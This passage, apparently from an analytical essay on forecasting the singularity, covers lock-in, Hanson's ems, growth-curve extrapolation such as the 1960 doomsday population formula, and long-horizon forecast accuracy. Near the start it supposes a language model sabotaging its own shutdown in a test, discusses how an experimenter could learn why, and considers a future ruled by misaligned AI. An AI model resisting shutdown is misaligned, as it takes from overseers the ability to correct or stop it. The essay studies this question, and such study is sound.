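In 2008, the researcher Mark Waser made nearly the opposite forecast. He argued that highly capable systems will tend towards ethics because it is an attractor in the space of intelligent behaviour. This is plausible as long as an agent gains from cooperation and has to fear retaliation. An agent that no longer needs anybody would need some other reason to care about ethics, and according to the orthogonality thesis it might not have one.

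Experiments on existing AI systems could provide evidence, but their results would be hard to interpret. Suppose a language model sabotages its own shutdown in a test. It might have reasoned that it can't finish its task once it is off, as the thesis predicts. Or it might be imitating the many people and fictional robots in its training text who try to stay alive. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by setting a task that shutdown would help complete. A model that resists shutdown in order to finish its task should then accept it, while a model that is imitating its training text might still resist.

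Convergence gives a forecaster a reason to raise the probability that humans lose control if someone builds very capable agents whose goals nobody has managed to set. It doesn't show how likely it is that someone will build such agents.

### What competition would produce

If many agents compete, whatever helps them win will become common, even if none of them wanted it to. Bostrom thought in 1998 that economic rationality would predict some of the behaviour of independent competing agents after the singularity, though he suspected there might be only one agent.

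Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) is the most detailed forecast of this type. An "em" (short for "emulation") is a computer model built from a scan of a particular human brain, and it behaves as the original person would. Hanson assumes that ems arrive before other forms of human-level AI, then applies standard social science, mostly economics, to work out how a society of ems would live.

Most of the forecast follows from the fact that ems are cheap to copy. Suppose it costs $1 an hour to run an em and its first employer pays $20. Anyone who owns hardware can profit by running another copy, so the number of ems rises and their wages fall until an extra copy earns only about $1 an hour. Today, wages can stay well above subsistence because it takes about twenty years to raise and train a new worker. Hanson concludes that most ems would earn close to subsistence and would be copies of a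 small number of unusually productive people. Humans could not compete with them for jobs, but those who owned shares or land could become rich, because the economy would grow far faster than it does now.

The weakest part of the book is its premise that brain emulation will come before other kinds of AI. Developers have made enormous progress with neural networks trained on data, while nobody is close to running a human brain on a computer. If other AI comes first, most of what Hanson infers from human psychology will not apply. His argument about wages would still hold, even for AI that does not resemble a person, because it requires only that workers be cheap to copy and that owners be free to copy them.

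Even if ems came first, their minds might not stay human for long. Owners would have a strong incentive to adjust them, and after many rounds of copying the most successful variants, today's psychology could be a poor guide. A government could also keep wages up by restricting copying. But if only a few governments did so, they would probably fall behind the rest, so the wage forecast depends on there being no power strong enough to stop competition everywhere.

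In 1998, Max More used economics to forecast the pace of change. He argued that a superintelligence, however fast it could think, would have to run experiments and wait for results. It would also need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, most of them much slower. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity noticeably improved, because they had to reorganise their work first. More therefore expected a "surge" instead of a singularity. Vinge thought that superhuman minds would soon have their own infrastructure and would no longer depend much on those left behind. If he was right, the delays More described would apply only to the first stage.

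The survivors' values are harder to predict from competition. Natural selection might favour the agents that care most about making copies of themselves, so that they eventually fill the universe. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives a good reason to doubt this. Human values affect how well people compete; a society of pacifists, for example, is bad at war. But AI systems might be equally good at gathering resources and winning conflicts whatever their final goals were. Rivals with different values could then use equally effective AI, and none would win because of its values. Instrumental convergence would then make the winner's values harder to predict, even as it made competitors' behaviour more predictable.

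### Tracks and lock-in

In his 1998 comments, Bostrom also proposed an approach that avoids most of these steps. People will create the first superintelligence, he reasoned, so they can influence what it values. If they make no serious mistake, it will share their values and remake the world accordingly. Each set of values that many influential people might plausibly hold at that time defines an attractor, a state of the world that contains as much as possible of what those people value. Bostrom called this the track hypothesis, because once events are on a track towards one of these states, they will continue until they reach it. A forecaster would have to find out who is likely to build superintelligence and what those people want, which is much easier than imagining what a superhuman mind would think.

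The hypothesis assumes that the builders succeed in giving a machine the values they intend. Finnveden and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how to do this. They think that if people keep building more capable AI without a solution, the result will probably be a world ruled by misaligned AI systems rather than a normal human world. The hypothesis also assumes that the machine's values stay fixed afterwards, and much of the later work concerns this second assumption.

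Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in as a large drop in uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run. They argue that artificial general intelligence would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen set of values for millions and perhaps trillions of years. They address three ways institutions have failed in the past.

People forget or misread what the founders of an institution wanted. An AI system that understood those wishes in detail could store them as digital data, with many copies in different places. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of being corrupted between checks. With three copies and a majority vote, the chance of a wrong result is 0.03%, and with five it is about one in 100,000. These figures hold only if the errors are independent. If all the copies are in one building, a single meteor strike could destroy them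 all.

Officials also drift away from the values they are supposed to serve. An institution run by AI could restart an unaltered copy of the original system to judge each hard decision. It could also consult many slightly different systems and follow the majority. Voting removes random drift, but it wouldn't help if every system learned the same fact and changed in the same direction. Finnveden and colleagues are less certain about this part of their argument, and they admit that they can't identify and exclude every possible source of drift.

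Finally, rivals and rebels overthrow institutions, but an institution with uncontested economic and military dominance could build enough loyal AI systems to watch everyone else and prevent them from making dangerous weapons. The main remaining threats would be alien civilisations and the eventual exhaustion of usable resources. Aliens aside, the three think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. They are more confident about millions of years on Earth, because a society willing to give up economic growth and new technology could avoid most causes of change.

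These claims are about what is feasible, not how likely anyone is to do it. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky chose lock-in as one of the weakest points of his argument that this may be the most important century in history. He called his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of a book by the philosopher William MacAskill, argues that immortal machines need not have permanent values. Firms, cities and nations can live more or less indefinitely, but their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age either, yet it "rots" as the systems around it change. Nor does immortality produce a single ruler, since it is easy to imagine immortals competing with each other. Hanson thinks values could plausibly be locked in only if a single AI very quickly became more capable than all of humanity combined, which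 he doubts will happen. Even then, he expects other civilisations to arrive in roughly a billion years.

MacAskill answers similar doubts in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He argues that past instability is weak evidence about the future because its main causes may disappear. Leaders die, they can't choose their successors' values, and new inventions upset what they built. Advanced technology could remove the first two causes, and the third would end once a society had discovered nearly everything there is to discover. Lasting stability wouldn't require a single dominant power, because countries could sign treaties and have AI systems enforce them. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably at first but always settles in one slot.

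The reply deals fairly well with Hanson's examples of firms and nations, whose members die and can't choose their successors' values. It is less convincing about software, the closest existing thing to the proposed institutions. Lock-in is also of limited use to a forecaster before it happens, as the roulette comparison shows. An observer can be sure that the ball will stop, and can list the slots, but can't say which one it will land in. MacAskill himself expects events this century to settle only about a third of the variance in the value of the long-term future.

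### How long a state would last

Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, offers a simple way to put numbers on persistence. Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions might affect the very distant future. Tarsney, a philosopher, wanted to know whether it survives the objection that we can't predict such effects. In his model, someone succeeds in putting the world into a target state, such as one in which an intelligent civilisation exists. Events that would undo the difference happen at a constant average rate of r per year. The probability that none has happened after t years is

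e^(−rt)

where e is about 2.718. If r is 0.1%, the state has a 37% chance of surviving for 1,000 years.

| Yearly rate r | After 100 years | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.005% | practically 0% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Tarsney counts two sorts of event that end the effect of saving a civilisation on what exists later. A war could destroy the saved civilisation, or, if nobody had saved it, another intelligent species could evolve and build a new one. The formula therefore also measures how long knowledge of an early state stays useful for predicting a later one.

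Tarsney's main example is a choice between spending $1 million on public health and spending it on preventing existential catastrophes. According to the published version of *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, prevention has the higher expected value if r is below about 0.0135% per year, in one version of the model where civilisation spreads to other stars. At that rate, a state has an 87% chance of lasting 1,000 years. For comparison, the astronomer Martin Rees gave humanity a 50% chance of surviving this century, which Tarsney converts into a yearly risk of about 0.69%. At that risk, a civilisation would have about a one in a thousand chance of lasting 1,000 years.

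Treating r as constant is questionable, because many people think that the present is unusually dangerous and that the risk will fall later. Tarsney replies that new technologies may bring new risks, as they did in the twentieth century. His model also begins 1,000 years from now, when any unusually dangerous period will probably be over. It therefore isn't meant for the first centuries after superhuman intelligence appears, when r could change greatly from decade to decade.

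The value of r is also unknown, and using an average can be misleading. Suppose that r is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%. The chance of surviving 1,000 years is then about 45%, nearly all of it from the case in which r is low. Using the average rate of 0.505% in the formula would give only 0.6%. Lock-in is the claim that r could become extremely small for some states, so even a modest probability that the claim is true dominates a forecast for the distant future.

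Finnveden and colleagues use the same arithmetic in the other direction. If a society has a fixed chance each year of entering a state that is almost impossible to leave, it will eventually end up in one. If that chance is 0.1% per year, the probability of this happening within 1,000 years is 63%. The calculation doesn't help predict which state it will be.

### Multiplying the premises

Arguments about goals, competition and lock-in need several premises at once, and their conclusions are often less probable than they feel. Someone might argue that the values of one institution will govern the distant future, as follows:

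1. Developers build AI that can do every task a human can.
2. They learn to give it the goals they intend.
3. One institution uses it to gain lasting dominance.
4. The leaders of that institution decide to make their values permanent.
5. Their AI systems keep those values without drifting.

Suppose that an argument has five premises, each 80% likely given that the ones before it are true. The probability that they all hold falls with each added premise, from 80% to 64%, 51%, 41% and finally 33%, so at least one of the five is probably false. If outside events then have a 0.1% chance per year of undoing the result, the chance that it both happens and lasts 1,000 years is about 12%.

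The 33% is the probability that all the premises are true, but the conclusion could still come true if some of them fail. For instance, one set of values could spread by persuasion, without any institution dominating the others. If the conclusion would hold in 30% of the cases where some premise fails, its total probability is 53%. Critics can also make an argument look weaker than it is by splitting it into more premises. Ten premises at 80% each give only 11%, but any extra premises that follow almost automatically from earlier ones should have probabilities much closer to 100%.

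The result is also very sensitive to the inputs. Five premises at 70% each give the chain a probability of 17%, and five at 90% give it 59%. Hardly anyone could defend a choice between 70% and 90% for a premise about the leaders of an institution that doesn't exist yet.

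## Extrapolating growth curves to a date

A forecaster can fit an equation to past measurements and calculate its values for later years without guessing what goals a machine will have or who will build it. Some equations give an infinite value at a definite date, which appeals to people who want a date for the singularity. The best-known forecast of this kind, "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", extrapolated world population to infinity on that day. The date has now passed, and the population is about 8.3 billion.

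### The 1960 population forecast

In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published an article in *Science* calculating that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Von Foerster was a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. The date he and his students calculated fell on his birthday.

People who study animal populations usually assume that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply quickly at first, then compete for food until their numbers level off. Von Foerster and his students argued that the human growth rate might instead rise with population, because people can communicate and form coalitions. A larger population would then be better at overcoming natural hazards and producing food.

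They tested the idea on 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958, after discarding estimates that seemed to copy one another. The best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the population and t is the year. They gave a margin of error of 5.5 years on the date. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%, which is remarkably little for two thousand years of history.

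### Why the curve reaches infinity

In exponential growth, the growth rate is the same however large the population is. Suppose instead that the rate is proportional to the population, so that it equals kN for some constant k. The number of people added per year is the growth rate times the population:

dN/dt = kN²

The easiest way to solve this is to look at 1/N. A small increase dN in the population changes 1/N by −dN/N², so

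d(1/N)/dt = −kN²/N² = −k

This means that 1/N falls by the same amount every year, and anything that does so reaches zero at a definite time. If we call that time T, then 1/N = k(T − t), and therefore

N = 1/(k(T − t))

As t approaches T, N grows without limit, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. Under exponential growth, 1/N also shrinks, but it halves over each fixed period, so it never reaches zero.

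The exponent in the 1960 formula is so close to 1 that the formula behaves almost exactly like this one. The predicted population doubles each time half of the remaining years pass. In 1960 about 67 years were left, so the next three doublings would take about 33, 17 and 8 years, and infinitely many doublings would fit into the 67 years.

### Thirty good years

The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates, rounded to the nearest hundred million. The last column gives the growth rate the formula requires, which is 0.99 divided by the number of years left.

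| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Yearly growth in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14% |

For three decades, the forecast erred mainly by being too low. The historian Alan MacEachern, in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), writes that it beat most demographers' projections throughout the 1970s and 1980s. The statistician Harold Dorn was wrong when he joked in 1962 that it would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability", a remark quoted in The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026). Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists a 1987 follow-up article titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

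MacEachern says population began to fall behind the formula in about 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, says it was still ahead in 1994. The formula and the population estimates are within about 2% of each other in both years, so the disagreement hardly matters.

The growth rate began falling much earlier than that. David Roodman, in an essay for Open Philanthropy, writes that it peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026) gives a peak of about 2.3% in 1963. The formula required only 1.5% to 1.7% in those years, so population was rising further above the curve just as its growth began to slow. That lead took about 25 years to disappear. Anyone comparing population totals with the forecast in 1985 would have concluded that it was working well, although the acceleration it relied on had ended before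 1970.

### Why growth slowed

The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen said in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". Dean Spears, an economic demographer, explained in the same article that the population boomed because sanitation, better nutrition and an understanding of germs helped more children survive, not because families started having many more children. Falling child mortality could cause only one boom, since it can't fall below zero, and parents tend to have fewer children once most of them survive.

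Spears said that experts on population already knew this in 1960, while Cohen said that nobody knew growth was about to peak. They could both be right, since experts could know that the boom must end without knowing when. The economist Javier Birchenall revisited the forecast in an essay for *Science* in October 2026. According to Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), he found that conventional projections repeatedly underestimated growth in the 1960s and 1970s. For a while, then, they were less accurate than the forecast he revisited, even though they were based on a better explanation. IBTimes UK reports that the demographer Peter McDonald considers fertility difficult to predict more than about ten years ahead.

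### What a good fit leaves open

The published margin of 5.5 years measures how precisely the data fix the date if the formula is right, with no allowance for the formula being wrong. Von Foerster and his students also calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, while they could do it to within about 10. All these margins are valid only if the formula keeps working. If it is about to fail, more data from before the break will narrow the margin around a wrong date.

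Whether growth appears to have followed a single law throughout history also depends on where the data begin. Birchenall pointed out that an observer in 200 BCE who extrapolated from Neolithic trends would have expected today's population by the year 1000. Growth had therefore slowed unexpectedly at least once before, but the 1960 estimates start too late to show it.

The same estimates can support quite different dates. *End of the world in 2026?* offers an interactive version of the formula and suggests moving doomsday to around 2100 and raising the exponent from 0.99 to 1.17, which also fits reasonably well. The fit is judged by eye, so it isn't strong evidence, but it shows how a later date can compensate for a larger exponent.

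Sandberg's review of singularity models describes a 1979 model by the political scientist Rein Taagepera in which population, technology and the use of non-renewable resources all affect each other. At first they produce the same kind of growth that von Foerster found. The next stage depends on which limit the population meets first. If resources run out, the population levels off and probably declines. If it becomes large while resources remain, it keeps accelerating but never reaches infinity. If recycling improves in time, the original pattern lasts until one of the other two outcomes takes over. In all three cases, von Foerster's curve would be an excellent fit to perfect data from the early period.

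We can't date the change from the infinity either, because an equation must stop applying before it reaches an infinite value but could stop at any earlier time. Demographers objected in the 1960s that a population can't double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy, as The Week recounts. The formula breaks this limit only in the spring of 2025, when it gives about 120 billion people, but real growth left the curve some thirty years earlier, at under 6 billion. The 1960 formula also fails when run backward. It puts a solitary "Adam" about 200 billion years ago, although astronomers of the time thought the universe was about 24 billion years old.

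The article is correct on one reading, which is that population would approach infinity *if* it kept growing as it had for two millennia. Pielke (2026) concludes in *Doomsday Friday* that the article, read this way, showed that the trend could not last another century, and it didn't. "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies" (1962), by the same authors, replied to the article's critics. A projection works out what follows from an assumption, while a forecast also claims that the assumption will hold. Calling the result a projection is a fair defence, but a projection gives no reason to expect anything in 2026.

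### Later fits, and later dates

Other researchers have since fitted curves to population and also to world output, the total value of what the world's economies produce. The three best-known attempts are by Hanson in 2000, the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette in 2001, and Roodman in 2020.

| Fit | How growth accelerates | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot | The growth rate rises with population | Infinite population in 2026.87, ± 5.5 years |
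| Johansen and Sornette | The growth rate rises as the remaining time shrinks, with oscillations | A singularity in 2052, ± 10 years |
| Hanson | Steady exponential growth, interrupted by sudden jumps to a much faster rate | A new jump, perhaps within a century, and no infinity |
| Roodman | The growth rate tends to rise with output, with random shocks | Infinite output, with 2047 as the median year |

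Johansen and Sornette's range begins in 2042, ten years after the 1960 range ends. Forty more years of data had moved the date by 25 years, more than four times the original margin. In a passage that Sandberg quotes, they call singularities "mathematical idealisations" that foreshadow a real and abrupt change of regime. They did not expect anything to become infinite, and they thought the change had already begun, since population growth had peaked around 1970. This is a sensible reading of such an equation, but it makes the date much less informative, because the change may begin eighty years before the date and the equation doesn't describe what comes afterwards.

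Hanson described economic history as a sequence of growth modes. The economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 1,000 years under farming, and every 15 years in the industrial era. The first jump made growth about 250 times faster, and the second about 65 times. Dividing 15 years by the same factors gives a doubling time of between three weeks and three months for the next mode. Each earlier mode lasted roughly eight doublings, multiplying output by a few hundred, before the next one took over. Eight industrial doublings would take about 120 years. Hanson said that this only weakly suggested a new mode within the next century, and he was right to be cautious, because the calculation extrapolates from only two jumps.

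Roodman's model is the most careful about chance. In it, the average growth rate of world output Y is

sY^B + δ

where s, B and δ are constants estimated from data going back to 10,000 BCE. Growth tends to speed up as the world gets richer if s and B are positive. Random shocks then push output above or below its expected path, so the model produces a whole distribution of dates and can also measure how surprising each period of history was. However, every path in that distribution follows the same equation with the same constants. The model allows for bad luck but not for a change like that of the 1960s, when the relationship itself stopped holding. Roodman recognised the danger. He wrote that the failure of the 1960 projection should "instill humility" in anyone trying to predict the human trajectory.

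Roodman's median of 2047 is within Johansen and Sornette's range, but the two fits use much the same historical data, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The oldest data are also very uncertain. Nobody counted the world's population in the year 1, and scholars' estimates range from under 200 million to 300 million or more. If there were 600 million people in 1700, average growth since the year 1 was 0.07% a year from a starting population of 170 million, but only 0.04% from 300 million. Ancient output is even harder to estimate, and researchers often get it by multiplying a guessed population by an income close to subsistence. Where a historian has filled a gap by assuming smooth growth, a smooth curve will fit well. The 1960 paper could exclude estimates copied from one another, but its remaining ancient figures were still guesses.

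With data this poor, it is hard to tell whether an economy accelerates continuously or jumps between steady growth rates. The difference matters a great deal for a forecast, because only the continuously accelerating curve leads to infinite output, which it reaches around the middle of this century.

### Whether AI could restart the acceleration

Knowing why growth accelerated would help more than a better fit, because a forecaster can then check whether the cause is still operating. Sandberg reviews a model by the economist Michael Kremer (1993) that supplies a possible cause. It has three parts:

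1. Better technology allows the same land to feed more people.
2. The population grows until everyone is back at subsistence.
3. More people have more ideas, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to the population.

Together these make the population's growth rate proportional to its size, which again gives dN/dt = kN². The second part stopped being true when people in richer countries began having fewer children. Technology kept improving, but the extra output no longer led to proportionally more people to have ideas.

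Slate Star Codex's *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019) argues that AI might restore the missing link between economic output and the number of researchers. Extra output could pay for more copies of an AI that does research, much as it would for more of Hanson's ems. Sandberg likewise concludes that extremely rapid growth would become likely if minds could be copied.

Whether this would lead to a finite-time singularity depends on how difficult new ideas become to find. If X stands for the level of technology, a simple version of the model is

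dX/dt = gX^φ

where φ (phi) combines the benefit of having more researchers with the growing difficulty of their work. If φ is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If it is above 1, X becomes infinite after 1/((φ − 1) × r) years, where r is the growth rate at the start. With r at 3% a year, that takes 33 years if φ is 2, 67 years if it is 1.5, and 333 years if it is 1.1. If φ is below 1, growth slows down instead. A modest error in φ can therefore move the date by centuries or remove it altogether. The population record can't supply the right value for AI, because it describes human researchers, who can't be copied.

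Recent work hasn't settled the matter. In *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, Naudé (2026) assumes that history had to pass six "hard steps", dates the start of the Industrial Revolution to about 1700, and argues that the growth spiral that followed began a terminal phase of human existence. Birchenall recommends the same caution with AI as with population. According to Alto Adige's *Un flop la stima del 1960 sulla crescita record della popolazione*, he accepts that the current pace of progress may be real and significant, but not that it makes constant acceleration inevitable.

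Another response to a failed curve is to reinterpret it. Francis Heylighen, a cybernetician whose work Sandberg reviews, argued that the slowdown in population growth since the 1970s is compatible with continuing acceleration, because parents now have fewer children and invest more in each. He may be right, but if the theory fits both accelerating and slowing population growth, population figures are no longer a test of it, and its supporters need to say which measurements would be.

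### Forecasts that change their own result

Von Foerster and his students hoped that people would prevent the outcome they had calculated. They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold the population steady as a thermostat holds a temperature. They estimated that it would have to cut the birth rate to about half its level at the time, or a little over two children per family. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level.

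A public forecast can change its own accuracy, because people who hear it may act to prevent what it describes or to bring it about, even unintentionally. A rumour that a bank will fail, for example, can make customers withdraw so much money that it does. To make an accurate public forecast, forecasters have to account for how people will respond to it.

Suppose that a disaster has an 80% chance of happening if nobody is worried, and that each percentage point in the published forecast lowers the chance by 0.6 points because people take precautions. If the published forecast is p, the true chance becomes

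0.8 − 0.6p

Publishing 80% would lower the true chance to 32%, making the forecast far too high. The only accurate forecast is 50%, because publishing it makes the true chance 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. A forecaster who cared only about her Brier score would publish 50%, but one who wanted to prevent the disaster would do better to publish a higher number.

Sometimes no public forecast is accurate. Imagine that a government acts only if the published chance of a catastrophe is at least 50%, and that its action cuts the true chance from 80% to 10%. Any forecast of 50% or more will be too high, and any lower forecast will be too low. This could easily happen with warnings about superhuman AI. A government might do nothing until it was fairly worried and then impose strict controls. If no catastrophe followed, people would still disagree about whether the warning had been wrong or had prevented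 one.

MacEachern found the 1960 forecast in *Time*, *The New York Times*, a series of comic strips, and textbooks on several subjects. In a 1971 abortion case before the US Supreme Court, someone cited it to show that the government had no compelling reason to favour population growth. A chemical industry witness had used it for a different purpose in 1963, telling a Canadian parliamentary committee that the coming population explosion made pesticides necessary to feed more people.

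MacEachern's *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* describes an archived letter that a woman in Nova Scotia sent to von Foerster that November, after reading about the article in *Time*. She wrote that the problem would soon solve itself if women could have only the children they wanted, and asked him to help change the law. He promised to use what influence he had. The forecast prompted her to write, but she already had her own reasons for wanting birth control.

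None of this is evidence that the article lowered the birth rate. The growth rate peaked between three and eight years after publication, which left little time for an article to change laws and family size around the world. Pielke attributes the later decline in family size to rising incomes, more schooling and urbanisation, none of which required the article's warning. The general alarm about overpopulation probably had more influence than any single forecast. It contributed to family planning programmes, and to India's forced sterilisations and China's one-child policy. Spears thinks birth rates would probably have fallen even without the coercion.

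## How accuracy falls with the horizon

The margin of error in the 1960 population forecast applied to a single date. Most forecasters need to know how their errors will grow as they look further ahead. For simple processes, statisticians can calculate this and check the result against old records. Human judgement takes much longer to test, because the outcomes have to be known first. In 2022, researchers scored a set of probabilities that experts had given at least 25 years earlier.

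### Two sources of error

In a random walk with drift, a quantity changes each year by a fixed amount, called the drift, plus a random shock that is independent of earlier shocks. A forecaster who doesn't know the drift can estimate it by averaging the yearly changes over the last m years, then extend that average h years ahead.

The forecast will be wrong for two reasons. First, new shocks keep arriving. If one year's shock has a standard deviation of s, its variance is s², and because the shocks are independent, h years of them have a variance of hs². Second, the estimated drift is slightly off. It is an average over m years of shocks, so its variance is s²/m. The forecast repeats this mistake every year, which makes it h times as large after h years and its variance h² times as large. Adding the two parts gives

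error variance = s²(h + h²/m)

The square root of this is the standard error, which is roughly how far off a typical forecast is. The table shows it for a forecaster with 50 years of data.

| Horizon | Error from new shocks | Error from the drift | Standard error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 5.0s | 3.5s | 6.1s |
| 50 years | 7.1s | 7.1s | 10.0s |
| 100 years | 10.0s | 14.1s | 17.3s |

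The two parts are equal when the horizon is as long as the record. Beyond that, the error in the estimated drift is the larger part, and the total error grows almost in proportion to the horizon. This happens sooner with a shorter record. Ten years of data give a standard error of 17.3s at 50 years, the same as fifty years of data give at 100 years. A longer record reduces only the drift part, so even with unlimited data the standard error at 100 years would be 10s.

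If the process stays the same, a forecast based on 50 years of data is less than three times as uncertain for a century ahead as for 25 years ahead, though it looks four times as far ahead.

### Technology costs

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this approach on technology costs. They used the logarithm of the cost, so a constant drift means the cost falls by the same percentage every year. This is a general form of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

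Farmer and Lafond gathered cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For every possible past date, they estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes and forecast the cost up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the horizon much as expected from the theory. After they divided each error by its expected size, the errors for different technologies and horizons followed roughly the same distribution. They had to make one adjustment, because shocks in neighbouring years tend to go in the same direction, which makes the errors larger than they would be under the simple formula.

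The usefulness of such a forecast depends on the drift as well as the error. According to their data, the cost of a transistor fell by about 39% a year over 38 years, with yearly noise of 0.24 on the logarithmic scale. With these figures, the simple formula gives a fall by a factor of about 22,000 over the next 20 years, with a standard error of a factor of almost four in either direction. A forecaster could be wrong by that much and still be right that transistors would become thousands of times cheaper. The cost of aluminium fell by only about 2% a year, with noise of 0.08. The same formula gives an expected fall of a third over 20 years, but the standard error is so large that aluminium could easily end up more expensive. Vinge's date for the singularity relied on computer hardware, which is close to the best case for this method.

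The test makes forecasting look slightly easier than it was, because Farmer and Lafond used each technology's whole record to decide whether its cost had fallen enough to include it. Forecasters at the time couldn't have seen that whole record. One of the 13 technologies they dropped was nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. Elsewhere they use American nuclear power as an example of how expert opinion can go wrong, since experts underestimated its cost by a factor of about three for several decades. Someone extrapolating an early fall in its cost might have done no better than the experts.

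Forecasters can also use Wright's law, by which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two laws on past data. When one law's forecast was too high, the other's was usually too high by a similar amount. Getting the same answer from both is therefore not much more reason for confidence than getting it from one.

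### Ten, 25 and 50 years of economic history

Most technology records are too short to test forecasts beyond 20 years, but some economic records cover about 150 years. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Lunsford and West (2024) tested six simple statistical models on 136 of these records, which track ten variables such as economic growth, inflation and interest rates in up to 18 countries. They started each model with 48 years of data, forecast the average over the next 10, 25 or 50 years, then moved forward one year and repeated the process.

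Every forecast was a range that should contain the true average 68% of the time. The best model depended on the variable. For variables that tend to return to a normal level, such as growth, one of the best models carried part of each year's departure from normal over into the next year. For variables that wander, such as interest rates, the best was a random walk without drift, whose forecast is today's level.

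| Model and variables | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial carry-over, for variables that return to normal | 70% (61–80%) | 66% (53–78%) | 54% (28–80%) |
| Random walk, for variables that wander | 70% (58–77%) | 72% (39–84%) | 78% (44–89%) |

The first figure in each cell is the median share of results inside the range, and the brackets show the middle half of the samples. At 10 years both models are reasonably well calibrated. At 25 years the medians are still good, but individual samples vary much more. Lunsford and West found no well-calibrated model of any kind at 50 years. In a quarter of the samples in the first row, at most 28% of results fell within a range meant to contain 68%.

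A model can also be badly calibrated by being too cautious. For variables like growth, the random walk gave 50-year ranges that contained practically every result, but they were about 24 times as wide as the simplest model's, which makes them almost useless for planning.

But the evidence at 50 years is thin. Once 48 years are set aside for the first estimate, each country's record has room for only about two 50-year periods that don't overlap, and the Second World War falls in one of them. The study shows that these models' error margins are unreliable at 50 years, but it would take much longer records to show that no model could do better. The abstract of a later version, published under the same title (Lunsford and West, 2026), gives conclusions only for 10 and 25 years.

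All these error margins assume that the process doesn't change. The test data include some changes, such as the wars and depressions of the twentieth century, and the margins still held up reasonably well at horizons of up to 25 years. But they are no guide to a change unlike any in the record. Suppose a cost has fallen by about 10% a year for 50 years, with yearly noise of 5%, and someone forecasts the next 50 years. If the cost stops falling after 25 of those years, it will end up about 12 times as high as the forecast. That is five standard errors away, which is practically impossible under the formula. Superhuman intelligence could change the drift, the noise and the list of things worth measuring, all at once.

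### A 25-year test of experts

People can allow for a coming change that does not appear in past data, so human judgement might do better than a formula over long horizons. The best evidence comes from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who began asking specialists for political forecasts in the 1980s. Most of his questions covered five years or less. In 2015, he and the journalist Dan Gardner wrote that the experts' accuracy had declined "toward chance five years out". Tetlock had also asked for some forecasts over 10 and 25 years, and *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reported the results.

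The questions were chosen to give long-range forecasters a chance. Borders and nuclear arsenals change slowly and for reasons that people partly understand, so forecasting them falls between the impossible, such as naming the American president 25 years ahead, and the obvious, such as saying that Iceland won't build a nuclear bomb. In 1988, 13 people, four of them experts on nuclear weapons, considered 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries. They gave the probability that each would officially declare itself a nuclear power, backed by at least one test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people did the same for a list of 21 that was mostly unchanged, and also gave probabilities for 40 possible secessions and border changes. Eleven of the 34 were experts on nuclear weapons and nine on borders.

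The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better. The base-rate column shows the score someone would have got by giving every question the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened. No forecaster could have known that share in advance, so this is a demanding standard.

| Subject and horizon | Events that happened | Base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
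| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

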